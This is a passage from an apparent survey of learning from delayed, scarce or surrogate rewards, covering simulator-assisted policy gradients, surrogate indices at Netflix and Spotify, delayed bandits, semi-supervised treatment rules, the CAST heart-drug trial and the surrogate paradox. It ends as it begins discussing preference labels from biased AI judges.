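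Liu and colleagues counted how often each method collapsed, meaning its median final return was less than half that of training on the costly data alone. The additional settings had only five repetitions each.

| Method | Collapses in 15 main settings | Collapses in 24 further settings |
|---|---|---|
| MFPG | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Simulator alone | 5 | 8 |

MFPG helped most when costly data was scarce. In Hopper with 1.2 times the normal friction, the gain was large with 100 or 200 costly steps per update and mostly vanished above 500, where there was less noise to remove.

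These comparisons treat simulation as free. If a simulated step cost a hundredth as much as a real one, taking 100 simulated steps per real step would double the total cost. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance for the same total budget would be 73 per cent of the variance without a simulator, compared with 46 per cent at the best ratio of simulated to real steps. At that correlation, 100 simulated steps per real step is the best ratio only if a simulated step costs about 1/5,600 as much as a real one.

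In another test, Liu and colleagues reversed the sign of the simulator's reward. An agent trained only in this simulator learnt to end each episode as quickly as possible instead of moving forward. MFPG did much better than both this agent and one trained only on data from the costly environment, because a strong negative correlation is as useful as a strong positive one. But a reversed reward is an easy case, since it contains the same information as the correct one. A simulator that rewarded something unrelated to moving forward would have a correlation near zero and would not help.

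### Training in the simulator alone

Training only in the simulator is substitution, and the resulting policy inherits the simulator's errors however long training lasts. This approach collapsed in 13 of the 39 settings but sometimes did very well. For Hopper with 1.2 times the normal gravity, it matched or beat an agent trained on 15 times as much real data, although results varied widely between repetitions. MFPG benefits less from a good simulator because it uses simulated episodes only to cancel noise in the real ones.

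The size of the mismatch did not reliably predict which case applied. Training in the simulator alone helped Hopper more at double the normal gravity than at half. Earlier methods that transfer what an agent has learnt in a simulator handle this risk with an upper limit on how far the best values in the two environments can differ. According to Khairy and Balaprakash, the designer has to know this limit in advance. MIN-UCB has the same difficulty with old ratings.

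The designer can also test the simulator-trained policy in the real environment. With 100 real trips for each of two policies, the difference between their average returns has a standard error of 0.14 times the standard deviation of a single return. This test is precise enough to detect a large drop in return but not a small one.

Liu and colleagues note that their estimator can also be used in methods that start training in a simulator and continue with real data. This could combine a fast start with updates that follow the real gradient. But MFPG is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, so the final policy can depend on where training on real data starts. For example, a robot that has learnt to hop in the simulator may learn the best way to hop on a real pavement, even if walking would earn a higher return.

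## Recommendations judged by outcomes that arrive late or rarely

A food-delivery platform sees its customers' clicks and orders within days, but it has no simulator that can predict their behavior over the next year, so it has to wait to learn whether a new recommender keeps them ordering. In medicine and economics, a surrogate outcome is an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. Here the surrogate outcomes might be a customer's orders, ratings and app visits in the first four weeks, and the true reward is the number of orders over the year.

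### Predicting a year from its first month

The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several surrogate outcomes into a single prediction, the surrogate index. The platform fits a model on last year's customers, whose records are complete, to predict a customer's orders over a year from the first four weeks. It then assigns new customers at random to the old or the new recommender, waits four weeks, and predicts each customer's orders for the year. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

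Athey and her co-authors applied the method to a job-training experiment in California. Employment rates from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35 per cent smaller than with nine years of actual data, a reduction that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many participants.

An effect estimated from the index can be more precise than one estimated from the actual outcome, because the index leaves out the chance events of later years. If the outcome has variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with the index, the index has variance ρ²σ². With plenty of historical data, the standard error of the estimated effect is ρ times what it would be with the actual outcome. A weaker index therefore gives a more precise estimate, whereas corrected estimates become less precise as the index weakens. At a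 correlation of zero, every customer gets the same prediction and the estimated effect is exactly zero, which is correct only if the recommender has no long-term effect.

The surrogate index is a form of substitution, so bias limits its accuracy. Suppose the platform has n customers in each group and the index misstates the effect by b. The index has a lower mean squared error than the actual outcome only if

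b² < 2(1 − ρ²)σ²/n

With a correlation of 0.5 and σ = 1, b must be below about 0.012 for 10,000 customers per group and below 0.0012 for a million. For a service with millions of users, the index's main benefit is saving time.

### What the prediction has to capture

The estimate is unbiased under three conditions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. The first is that the experiment assigns actions at random, or at least that nothing unmeasured influences both the assignment and the outcomes. The second is surrogacy, which the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. In symbols,

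A ⊥ Y | S, X

where A is the action, Y the long-term outcome, S the surrogate outcomes and X the customer's characteristics beforehand. Once the platform knows S and X, knowing which recommender the customer had must not improve its prediction of Y. The third condition, comparability, is that the same S and X predict the same Y in the historical data as in the experiment. It fails if, for example, a rival platform has opened since last year and customers now leave more easily.

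For surrogacy to hold, it isn't enough that the action affects the outcome only through the early measurements, though people often summarise it that way. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unmeasured cause may still affect both the early measurements and the outcome.

Suppose that among past customers each extra order in the first four weeks goes with five more orders over the year, mostly because people who like takeaways order more in both periods. A voucher raises early orders by 0.4 per customer. The index predicts two extra orders over the year, but the voucher hasn't changed how much customers like takeaways. If its effect ends after four weeks, the true gain is 0.4 orders. If customers also start to wait for the next voucher and place 0.6 fewer orders later, the voucher lowers the total by 0.2.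 Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like this, where the early measurement improves while the long-term outcome gets worse.

Adding early measurements makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect of the voucher. For instance, the share of orders placed with a voucher might show that customers are waiting for discounts. But more measurements don't necessarily remove the influence of an unmeasured taste for takeaways.

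The platform can't detect such errors from the experiment until the long-term outcomes arrive, because it has no paired observations for the new recommender before then. A company can at least check the method on old experiments. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

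### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a larger check using Netflix's A/B tests, which assign users at random to the current version of the product or to one of several new versions, called arms. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, they examined 1,098 arms from tests of personalisation algorithms. They predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome on each of the first 14 days, then compared each arm's predicted effect with its measured effect.

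The paper reports that the 14-day index would have led to the same launch decision as the 63-day effect about 95 per cent of the time. The paper counts an arm as worth launching if its 63-day effect was positive and statistically significant. Of the launches based on the index, 79 per cent would have been right, and they would have included 65 per cent of the arms worth launching. The index was never favourable for an arm whose 63-day effect was significantly negative.

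These percentages are consistent with about 105 of the 1,098 arms being worth launching. The index would have launched 86 arms, of which 68 were worth launching and 18 were not, and would have missed the other 37 good arms. Never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results for about 90 per cent of arms, so the index's 95 per cent is only about five percentage points better.

The paper also describes the 95 per cent as agreement between significance tests, but its own figures make that impossible. The effect was not significant for about 79 per cent of arms after 63 days and about 86.5 per cent with the index, so the two tests could agree on at most about 92.5 per cent of arms.

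The two estimates are also not independent. They use the same users, and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so a chance rise in those days raises both. This makes the index look more accurate than it is. But the 63-day results are noisy too, and some of the index's apparent mistakes may be due to that noise.

Zhang and colleagues argue that faster tests make up for the missed launches. A company that finds 65 per cent of its good ideas needs about 1.5 times as many tests to find the same number, but cutting the test from two months to two weeks lets it run up to four times as many. This assumes that the company has enough ideas to test, that extra tests cost little, and that the effects of different changes add up.

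The simplest approach is to predict a metric from its own early values. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls such a prediction an autosurrogate. Autosurrogates may perform poorly for rare events, new products and changes that trade engagement against revenue. For example, if 1 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, two weeks of data contain few cancellations to predict from.

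A service with many past experiments can instead learn how effects on early metrics relate to effects on the long-term outcome. In the voucher example, the relationship across customers is five orders over the year for each early order. If earlier promotions had raised yearly orders by only one for each early order they added, the platform would use one instead of five. The platform must also allow for noise, because when true effects are small, the groups in each experiment differ mainly in how many keen customers they happen to contain. A plain regression across experiments then gives a figure close to the misleading five.

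Netflix built a decision metric in this way, as a weighted combination of several early metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used 123 past A/B tests to estimate the total gain from choosing which changes to launch by the new metric and by the old one. Netflix adopted the new metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

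### Updating a forecast as each day arrives

A surrogate index uses a fixed set of early measurements, but a service collects more data every day. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses this incoming data in a bandit algorithm for recommending new podcasts on Spotify. The actions are podcast shows, and the reward is the number of days on which a user listens to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. An algorithm that learned only from this reward would have to recommend new shows for two months without any feedback on them.

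The method treats a show's average listening on each of the 59 days as an unknown list of numbers. Data from older shows supply a starting belief about that list, including how strongly the early days predict the later ones. A Bayesian filter, a rule for revising such a belief whenever new data arrive, then updates all 59 numbers at once. With a single early measurement, the update for a show's long-term value is

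new estimate = L + c/(s² + v/n) × (observed − expected)

Here L is the average long-term value of past shows, and "expected" is their average early listening. Early listening has variance s² between shows and variance v between listeners to the same show. The covariance between a show's early listening and its long-term value is c, and n is the number of listeners so far.

Suppose past shows averaged 1.0 listening days in the first week and 3.6 over two months, with standard deviations between shows of 0.3 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The first 100 listeners to a new show average 1.4 days in the first week, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between listeners. Then c is 0.36, and the estimate rises to

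3.6 + 0.36/(0.09 + 0.0225) × 0.4 = 4.9 days

Its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.05. Recommending the show to more people can lower it only to 0.9. Lowering it further requires waiting, because some shows with a strong first week fade later.

The algorithm chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws a long-term value for each show from the current posterior distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. As data from the later days arrive, actual listening replaces the forecast.

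The filter avoids some of the problems of the surrogate index. It allows for what early listening doesn't reveal about a show, and it learns c by comparing shows, each with thousands of listeners, rather than by comparing keen listeners with casual ones. But it assumes that new shows resemble old ones. If producers learn to make shows with a gripping first week and little to keep listeners afterwards, the forecasts will be too high until data from the later days arrive.

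### Podcasts in simulation

The data covered 400 shows in 8.77 million records, each tracking one user's listening to one show. McDonald and colleagues learnt the starting belief from 200 shows released in late 2021 and tested the algorithm on 200 released in early 2022. The middle half of shows averaged between 2.6 and 4.6 listening days, so finding the good ones could make a large difference. With unlimited listeners, data from the first eight days would explain half the variance in long-term value between shows, and data from a month would explain 95 per cent.

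The tests were simulations based on these logs. Whenever an algorithm recommended a show, the simulation picked one of that show's listening records at random and revealed it day by day. All four algorithms used Thompson sampling but learnt from different data:

- the impatient bandit, which used each day's listening as it arrived
- a delayed version, which waited for the full reward
- a proxy version, which used only whether the user came back on the second day
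- an oracle, which saw all 59 days at once

Over 180 simulated days, the proxy version did as well as the impatient bandit for about a month, then settled on mediocre shows and stopped improving. The delayed version did badly until the first full rewards arrived. The impatient bandit's performance was closer to the oracle's than to that of either other version.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the paper, also simulates a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaces the oldest every day. The impatient bandit had less than half the total regret of the delayed and proxy versions. The delayed version did no better than the second-day proxy because a show left the catalogue at about the time its first full rewards arrived. The impatient bandit did about as badly as the delayed version when it started with an uninformative belief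 instead of one learnt from older shows. Most of its advantage therefore comes from paired observations of early and late listening to other shows.

The expanded version also proves an upper bound on the expected regret in each day's batch of recommendations. Apart from a small rounding term, this bound equals the bound for waiting multiplied by e^(−V), where V measures how much information the incomplete records add to the complete ones. For normally distributed data, e^(−V) is the standard deviation of a show's estimated value with the incomplete records divided by the standard deviation without them. In the example above, before any full rewards arrive, this factor approaches 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 as the number of listeners grows. That limit is √(1 − ρ²), as in the bounds for restaurants with delivery times, but ρ is now the correlation between shows. On Spotify's figures, the factor would be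 about 0.71 after eight days and 0.22 after a month.

### Podcasts in a live test

The expanded version also reports a two-month live A/B test on a row of suggested podcasts on Spotify's home page, with hundreds of millions of users. Spotify ranked the podcasts by the probability that the user would try the show, multiplied by the number of days the user was then likely to listen over the next 60. The control estimated listening days only from users who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default. The treatment estimated listening days with the filter.

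| Change relative to control | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| First listens per recommendation | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per recommendation | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per recommendation | over +50% | over +10% |

For recent shows, the gain came from more people trying the recommended shows and from those people listening longer. Dividing 1.5 by 1.3 gives a rise of roughly 15 per cent in listening days per first listen. Across all shows, first listens fell slightly while long-term listening rose, so a company that judged the test by first listens alone would have rejected the new version.

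The live test also addresses a weakness of the simulations, which used records from people who had discovered a show by any route, including search. Such listeners may be more loyal than people who follow a recommendation. But the test evaluates only the filter, not the whole bandit algorithm, because both versions always ranked shows by estimated score and did no deliberate exploration. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues explain that exploration was not a priority for the team that ran the test.

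### When early observations shorten the delay

Early data were clearly useful at Spotify, but they aren't guaranteed to help elsewhere. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, work out when early observations reduce the worst-case regret. In their model, the agent picks one of K actions and immediately sees one of S possible states, such as "downloaded" or "ignored". It learns the loss, a number between 0 and 1, only d rounds later. The action affects the loss only through the state, so surrogacy holds by assumption.

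If the average loss of each state is fixed, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows as

√((K + min(S, d))T)

apart from logarithmic factors. Without early observations it grows as √((K + d)T). The states therefore help when there are fewer of them than rounds of delay. With four actions, three states, a delay of 100 and 10,000 rounds, the formulas give 265 and 1,020.

The algorithm, MetaBIO, first waits until it has seen d losses for a state. After that, whenever the state comes up, it immediately uses a slightly optimistic estimate of the state's average loss instead of waiting for the actual loss. Collecting d losses for each of the S states takes about Sd observations, which is why having many states is a problem.

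Early observations don't improve the worst case if the losses attached to states can change arbitrarily, but they can help even when the relationship between actions and states changes freely. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020), which introduced this kind of model, gives the example of book recommendations. The popularity of each book shifts over time, but the probability that someone reads a book after downloading it stays constant. The model also requires that probability to be the same for every book, so it wouldn't fit a dull book that people download for its attractive cover but don't read.

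In simulations with three states and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than an algorithm that ignored the states. The advantage shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12. With 14 states and a delay of only four rounds, MetaBIO did worse than the algorithm that ignored them. Esposito and colleagues therefore offer a second version that starts by ignoring the states and switches to MetaBIO only once the accumulated delay is large enough to justify it.

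The delay is measured in rounds rather than days, which favours large services. A platform that makes 10,000 recommendations a day and waits 60 days has a delay of 600,000 rounds. There are only 1,024 possible patterns of listening over ten days, so the platform could treat each as a separate state. Over 20 days there are more than a million, too many to learn separately. The podcast filter can handle longer records because it assumes they follow a normal distribution and therefore needs only averages and covariances.

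### Learning from logs with few ratings

Most customers never leave a rating, so some outcomes stay missing however long the platform waits. The platform may also have to learn off-policy, which means improving its policy using existing logs of what an older policy did, without trying out new actions. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems.

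Their method, HyPeR, uses plentiful side signals, which they call secondary rewards, to make better use of the few true ones. It is easiest to follow as an estimate of the average rating that a new policy would get. Each logged order contributes

A + w(B − C) + (o/p) × w(r − B)

A is the predicted rating averaged over the restaurants the new policy might pick for this customer. C is the prediction for the restaurant the customer ordered from, and B is the same prediction updated with the secondary rewards, such as delivery time. The weight w is the new policy's probability of choosing that restaurant divided by the old policy's. If the customer left a rating, r is that rating and o is 1. Otherwise, o is 0 and the last term is zero. The probability that a customer leaves a rating is p.

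Suppose that p is 0.2, w is 1, A is 4.1 and C is 4.0. The delivery was slow, so B is 3.4, and the customer would give the meal 3 stars. If the customer doesn't rate the order, it contributes 4.1 − 0.6 = 3.5. If the customer rates it, the order contributes 3.5 − 5 × 0.4 = 1.5. The probability-weighted average is 3.1. If the platform ignored delivery time and used C in place of B, the contributions would be 4.1 and −0.9. Their weighted average is also 3.1, but the two values differ by 5 instead of 2.

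The variance that comes from not knowing whether a customer will leave a rating is

(1 − p)/p × w² × (r − B)²

which is 0.64 in the example and 4 without the delivery time. The first factor is 4 if one customer in five leaves a rating and 99 if one in a hundred does, so a better prediction is worth most when ratings are rare. HyPeR applies the same correction to the policy gradient. Takehi and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate is unbiased if the old policy gave every action some chance of being chosen, and that its variance is lower whenever the secondary rewards improve the prediction.

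The method also assumes that p depends only on what the platform knew before it chose the action. This assumption doesn't hold when ratings come mainly from annoyed customers. It also fails in one of the paper's own examples, where an online shop can observe a purchase only if the customer clicked on the product, because the click comes after the recommendation. The platform would have to model the probabilities in these cases separately.

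HyPeR can also deliberately substitute secondary rewards for some of the true reward, by mixing in their gradient with a weight γ between 0 and 1. This introduces bias but reduces variance, because the secondary rewards are never missing. The designer chooses γ by training policies on resampled logs and evaluating them on held-out logs. In simulations with 2,000 logged cases and very rare true rewards, policies trained with γ = 0.3 earned more true reward than policies trained with γ = 0.

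The paper's other test used the Kuaishou video data, on which Ji and colleagues had tried MLA-UCB. The reward was again watching time relative to the video's length, and the researchers hid it at random in 80 per cent of 1,000 logged cases. HyPeR did far better than methods that used only the true reward or only a secondary one.

However, two of the four secondary rewards were computed from the true reward. One recorded whether the user watched for at least twice the video's length, and the other whether the user watched less than half of it. Both were available even when the true reward was treated as missing, so the algorithm always had a rough measure of how long the user had watched. The other two, the video's length and the time since its upload, don't depend on the user's response. A test with real clicks or comments as secondary rewards would better show how much HyPeR saves in practice.

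## Treatment rules learned from health records

Hospital records list thousands of patients' treatments, but whether a treatment worked is often recorded only in a doctor's free-text notes, and someone has to read the whole chart to find out. Diagnostic codes and mentions of particular words are available for every patient, but they are too inaccurate to replace the outcome. *Semi-Supervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning and Value Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues, 2023) combines a few hand-read outcomes with many of these surrogates to learn a treatment rule, which is a policy for choosing each patient's treatment over time.

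Their application concerns two drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, infliximab and adalimumab. A doctor chooses one at the start and chooses again after six months. The true reward is whether the patient has responded at six months (Y₁) and at twelve months (Y₂), with 1 for a response and 0 for none.

### Working backwards from the second decision

Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action, assuming that the agent chooses well afterwards. With two decisions, it starts from the last one:

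Q₂(H₂, A₂) = E[Y₂ | H₂, A₂]

Q₁(H₁, A₁) = E[Y₁ + maxₐ Q₂(H₂, a) | H₁, A₁]

H₁ and H₂ are the patient's history before each decision, and A₁ and A₂ are the drugs. Suppose a patient responded at six months, and the model for the second decision estimates her chance of responding at twelve months as 50 per cent on infliximab and 60 per cent on adalimumab. Her total for the first regression is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 whichever drug she actually took next, so a poor second choice does not lower the first drug's estimated value.

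Sonabend-W and colleagues model each Q-function with a linear regression. The rule is to give adalimumab whenever the terms involving that drug add up to more than zero.

Missing outcomes are unusually difficult to handle here because Y₁ is both a reward and part of the history used to predict Y₂. If nobody has read a patient's chart, the second regression is missing both an input, Y₁, and its outcome, Y₂.

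### Correcting the imputed outcomes

The method fills in the missing outcomes in three steps. It first trains a flexible model, such as a random forest, on the labelled patients to predict their outcomes from everything in the record, including the surrogates. The surrogates help to show whether a drug worked, but a doctor can't use them to choose the drug because they appear only after treatment.

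The second step, refitting, corrects the model's errors. The algorithm splits the labelled patients into groups and predicts each group's outcomes with a model trained on the other groups. It then regresses the prediction errors on the features in the Q-functions, including the drug, and adds the fitted error to each prediction. In the third step, it runs Q-learning on the unlabelled patients with the corrected predictions.

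Suppose the model predicts a 55 per cent response rate on adalimumab, when the true rate is 45 per cent, and correctly predicts 50 per cent on infliximab. Without refitting, adalimumab looks better by five points. Refitting lowers the adalimumab prediction by ten points, so adalimumab then looks worse by five. Refitting corrects each action separately, as in the example of the burger bar and the noodle shop, but here the correction can also vary with age, sex and every other feature in the regression.

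The corrected predictions can still be poor for individual patients. That does not bias the result, because a least-squares regression of Y on features X depends on Y only through the average of X × Y. Refitting makes

E[X(Y − predicted Y)] = 0

so the predicted outcomes lead to the same regression line as the true ones in a large sample.

Because Y₁ is also a feature, the second regression needs the averages of Y₁² and Y₁Y₂. The method predicts and corrects these separately, since squaring a predicted Y₁ would give the wrong average. For example, if half the patients respond and the records don't show which half, every patient gets a prediction of 0.5, whose square is 0.25. The true average of Y₁² is 0.5, because Y₁ is always 0 or 1.

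Sonabend-W and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their estimates are at least as precise as those from the labelled patients alone if the refitting step includes some extra terms. The gain depends on how much of the outcome's noise the records explain. The proof requires the labelled patients to be a random sample, which a hospital can ensure by drawing charts at random before anyone reads them. The proof holds even if the linear Q-functions are wrong, but the resulting rule may then not be the best one.

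### Estimating a rule's value

A hospital would also want to know how well patients would do under the new rule, although their doctors followed no such rule. The Q-functions give one answer, which is biased if they are wrong. The paper therefore adds a correction based on propensity scores, the estimated probabilities that a patient with a given history receives each drug. Each patient contributes

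Q₁ + w₁(Y₁ + Q₂ − Q₁) + w₂(Y₂ − Q₂)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the predictions under the rule. The weight w₁ is 0 if the doctor's first choice differed from the rule's, and otherwise 1 divided by the probability of that choice. The weight w₂ is w₁ times the same quantity for the second choice.

With a single decision, this reduces to Q + w(Y − Q), where Q is the outcome model's prediction, Y is the observed outcome, and w is the weight, which is zero for patients who did not receive the recommended treatment. Suppose the rule recommends adalimumab for a certain type of patient, half of these patients received it, and 50 per cent of those who received it responded. The correct weight for those who received it is 2. If the outcome model wrongly predicts 60 per cent, the average contribution is still correct, at 0.6 + ½ × 2 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.5. If the model correctly predicts 50 per cent but the weight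 is wrongly set to 2.5, the prediction errors average zero and the result is again 0.5. If both are wrong, the result is 0.6 + ½ × 2.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.475.

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the rule's true value if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. The weight w₂ is also unknown for unlabelled patients, because a doctor's second choice may depend on whether the first drug worked. The algorithm predicts w₂ and its products with the outcomes, then corrects these predictions using the labelled patients.

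Double robustness does not protect against reasons for treatment that are missing from the records. If doctors prefer adalimumab for patients who look frail, and nobody writes this down, both models are wrong and better surrogates would not help.

### Simulated patients

The main simulations had two decisions and 1,000 repetitions of each setting. In the simpler version, outcomes were continuous and each surrogate was the outcome plus noise, rounded down. A second version imitated the hospital data, with yes-or-no outcomes and many more features. The table compares the method with Q-learning on labelled patients alone. The treatment effects come from the simpler version, and the values of the rule come from both. The last column converts the gain in precision into labels.

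| Estimate | Labelled and unlabelled patients | Reduction in standard error, as a factor | Labels needed for the same precision without unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects | 135 and 1,272 | 1.57–1.71 | 330–390 |
| Treatment effects | 500 and 10,000 | 1.73–1.86 | 1,500–1,730 |
| Value of the rule | 135 and 1,272 | 1.02–1.27 | 140–220 |
| Value of the rule | 500 and 10,000 | 1.03–1.66 | 530–1,380 |

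The gain was much larger for the estimates of the treatment effects, which determine the rule, than for the estimate of the rule's value. The treatment effect estimates had negligible bias, and deliberately misspecifying the Q-functions changed the gain little.

The results are less favourable with more decisions. With 1,000 or 1,500 labelled patients and three to seven decisions, the standard errors of the treatment effects again fell by about half, but the imputed outcomes introduced some bias. For the first of seven decisions, adding the unlabelled patients raised the average bias from 0.01 to 0.14 and lowered the standard error from 0.19 to 0.08. The typical error, which combines the two, fell from 0.19 to about 0.16. For the last two decisions, adding the unlabelled patients increased the typical error. The bias cancels much of the gain in precision, although Sonabend-W and colleagues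 describe it as low.

### Patients with inflammatory bowel disease

The real data covered 135 labelled and 1,272 unlabelled patients from two Boston-area hospitals. The surrogates were 15 features that software extracted from the notes, such as mentions of bowel surgery. Standard errors in the two Q-functions fell by factors of 1.9 to 3.2, which would be equivalent to having 510 to 1,360 labelled patients.

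The upper figure is too high, because reading all 1,272 unlabelled charts would reduce the standard errors by a factor of only √(1,272/135), or about 3.1. This is probably because the paper's formula for standard errors treats the unlabelled sample as infinitely large. Allowing for its actual size reduces a typical gain from a factor of 2.4 to about 2.0, or from the equivalent of about 780 labels to about 520. The simulations avoid this problem because they measure how much the estimates vary between repetitions.

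Even the smaller gain affects the conclusions. At the second decision, the method estimates that adalimumab raises the chance of response by 22 percentage points for a man and lowers it by 29 points for a woman, when their other features are at their reference values. This 51-point difference between the sexes has a standard error of 11 points. Using only the labelled patients, the estimated difference is 39 points with a standard error of 28, which could easily be due to chance.

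The evidence for the whole rule is much weaker. Its estimated value is 0.87 responses per patient, out of a possible two (standard error 0.40), compared with 0.85 (standard error 0.49) for the rule learnt from labelled patients alone. The paper cites these values as evidence that the latter rule is far from optimal, but a difference of 0.02 is far too small to show this.

Some treatment sequences were also rare. Only 27 patients, about 2 per cent of the total, switched from infliximab to adalimumab, so the labelled sample probably contains two or three of them. The model for the second decision has no term that lets the choice of drug depend on whether the first one worked. This simplifies the imputation, but a doctor would usually want to consider the first response.

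### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The refitting step works because the labelled patients include some who took each drug. Doctors treating heart attack survivors in the 1980s lacked such evidence for drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were a known risk factor for sudden death, but nobody knew whether suppressing them reduced the risk.

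An earlier pilot study compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record. The pilot was designed to find drugs that suppressed the extra beats and was too small to measure their effect on deaths.

The main trial recruited patients who, after a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and the trial kept only those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had improved the surrogate for every patient in the comparison. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to the active drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which one each patient was taking.

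The investigators stopped both drugs early because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* lists the deaths after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. They were supposed to prevent arrhythmic death and cardiac arrest, but Wiki Journal Club gives the rate of these events as 5.7 per cent on the drugs and 2.2 per cent on placebo.

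In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death. At the death rates in the table, a trial needs about 370 patients per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm. The pilot had about 100 per group if it divided its patients equally.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1992)* reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk. They stopped this part early too, after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

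These results do not show that the drugs harm everyone with heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of later evidence, argues that doctors have often applied the results to conditions the trial did not study.

### The surrogate paradox

These drugs are an example of the surrogate paradox, like the voucher that raised early orders but lowered the year's total. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group, where the surrogate is a regular heartbeat and the outcome is survival for a year.

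| Group | Regular heartbeat | Of whom survive | Irregular heartbeat | Of whom survive | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 500 | 490 (98%) | 500 | 460 (92%) | 950 |
| Drug | 900 | 810 (90%) | 100 | 84 (84%) | 894 |

In both groups, patients with a regular heartbeat are more likely to survive, and the drug gives many more patients a regular heartbeat. A model trained on the placebo group would predict 900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.92 = 974 survivors on the drug, a gain of 24. In fact, 56 fewer patients survive on the drug than on the placebo.

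A simple equation shows how this can happen. Suppose that

Y = aS + bU + cA

where Y is the outcome, S the surrogate, U the patient's underlying health, which nobody measures, and A is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for others. If the drug raises S by d, it changes the outcome by ad + c. But among untreated patients, each extra unit of S goes with a change of a + bk in the outcome, where k is the average difference in U between patients who differ by one unit of S. The two quantities can have opposite signs.

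One route is a direct harmful effect, where c is negative and outweighs the benefit ad. The drug in the table lowers survival by eight points regardless of the patient's heartbeat. Encainide and flecainide probably caused harm this way, since arrhythmic deaths rose even though the extra beats fell.

The surrogate and the outcome can also share a common cause, such as the taste for takeaways in the voucher example. If a is −1 and bk is 3, patients do two points better for each unit their surrogate is higher, but raising the surrogate makes them worse. Healthier people walk more and live longer, but a pill that made frail patients walk further could strain their hearts. Extra heartbeats may also be partly a sign of a damaged heart, and we cannot tell from the trial how much harm the extra beats themselves cause.

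The paradox can also arise without a direct effect or a common cause, if the drug raises the surrogate mainly in patients for whom a higher surrogate worsens the outcome. Suppose that in half the patients the drug raises the surrogate by two points, and each point lowers the outcome by one. In the other half, each point would raise the outcome by three, but the drug doesn't affect their surrogate. On average, the drug raises the surrogate by one point, and each point of surrogate would raise the outcome by one, yet the drug lowers the average outcome by one.

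Even if a side signal correlates strongly with the reward, substituting it for the reward can give an estimated treatment effect with the wrong sign. Suppose that a blood test has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a patient's health score equals the test result if the patient takes a placebo, and the test result minus 5 if the patient takes the drug. The drug raises the test result by 2 points, so it lowers the health score by 3. The correlation between the test result and the health score is exactly 1 within each group and still 0.97 when the groups are combined, because the differences between patients are much larger than the drug's effect.

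When a surrogate takes only two values, the paradox cannot occur if the surrogacy condition holds. The condition fails in the heartbeat example because patients with a regular heartbeat have a 98 per cent chance of survival on placebo but a 90 per cent chance on the drug. Detecting this difference requires the true outcomes of treated patients.

Following a modest number of patients for the full year can prevent a false conclusion. Suppose doctors do this for 100 randomly chosen patients on the drug. Their survival would be about eight percentage points below the model's prediction, with a standard error of about three points. The refitting step subtracts this gap, which turns the predicted benefit of 2.4 points into an estimated loss of 5.6, although it would take more patients to establish that the loss is real.

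## Human labels supplemented by AI judges

True outcomes are scarce for language models, as they are in hospital records, because a person often has to decide whether an answer is good. Developers usually show someone two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. This preference label is the true reward here, or at least the closest observable thing to it. The side signal is the label that an AI judge, another model, gives to the same pair.

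AI judges cost little, but their errors are systematic. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, by Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), lists known biases towards longer answers, answers from models similar to the judge, and whichever answer comes first.

### How preference labels train a language model

A reward model gives each answer a score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, two answers with scores r₁ and r₂ have

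probability that the first is preferred = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

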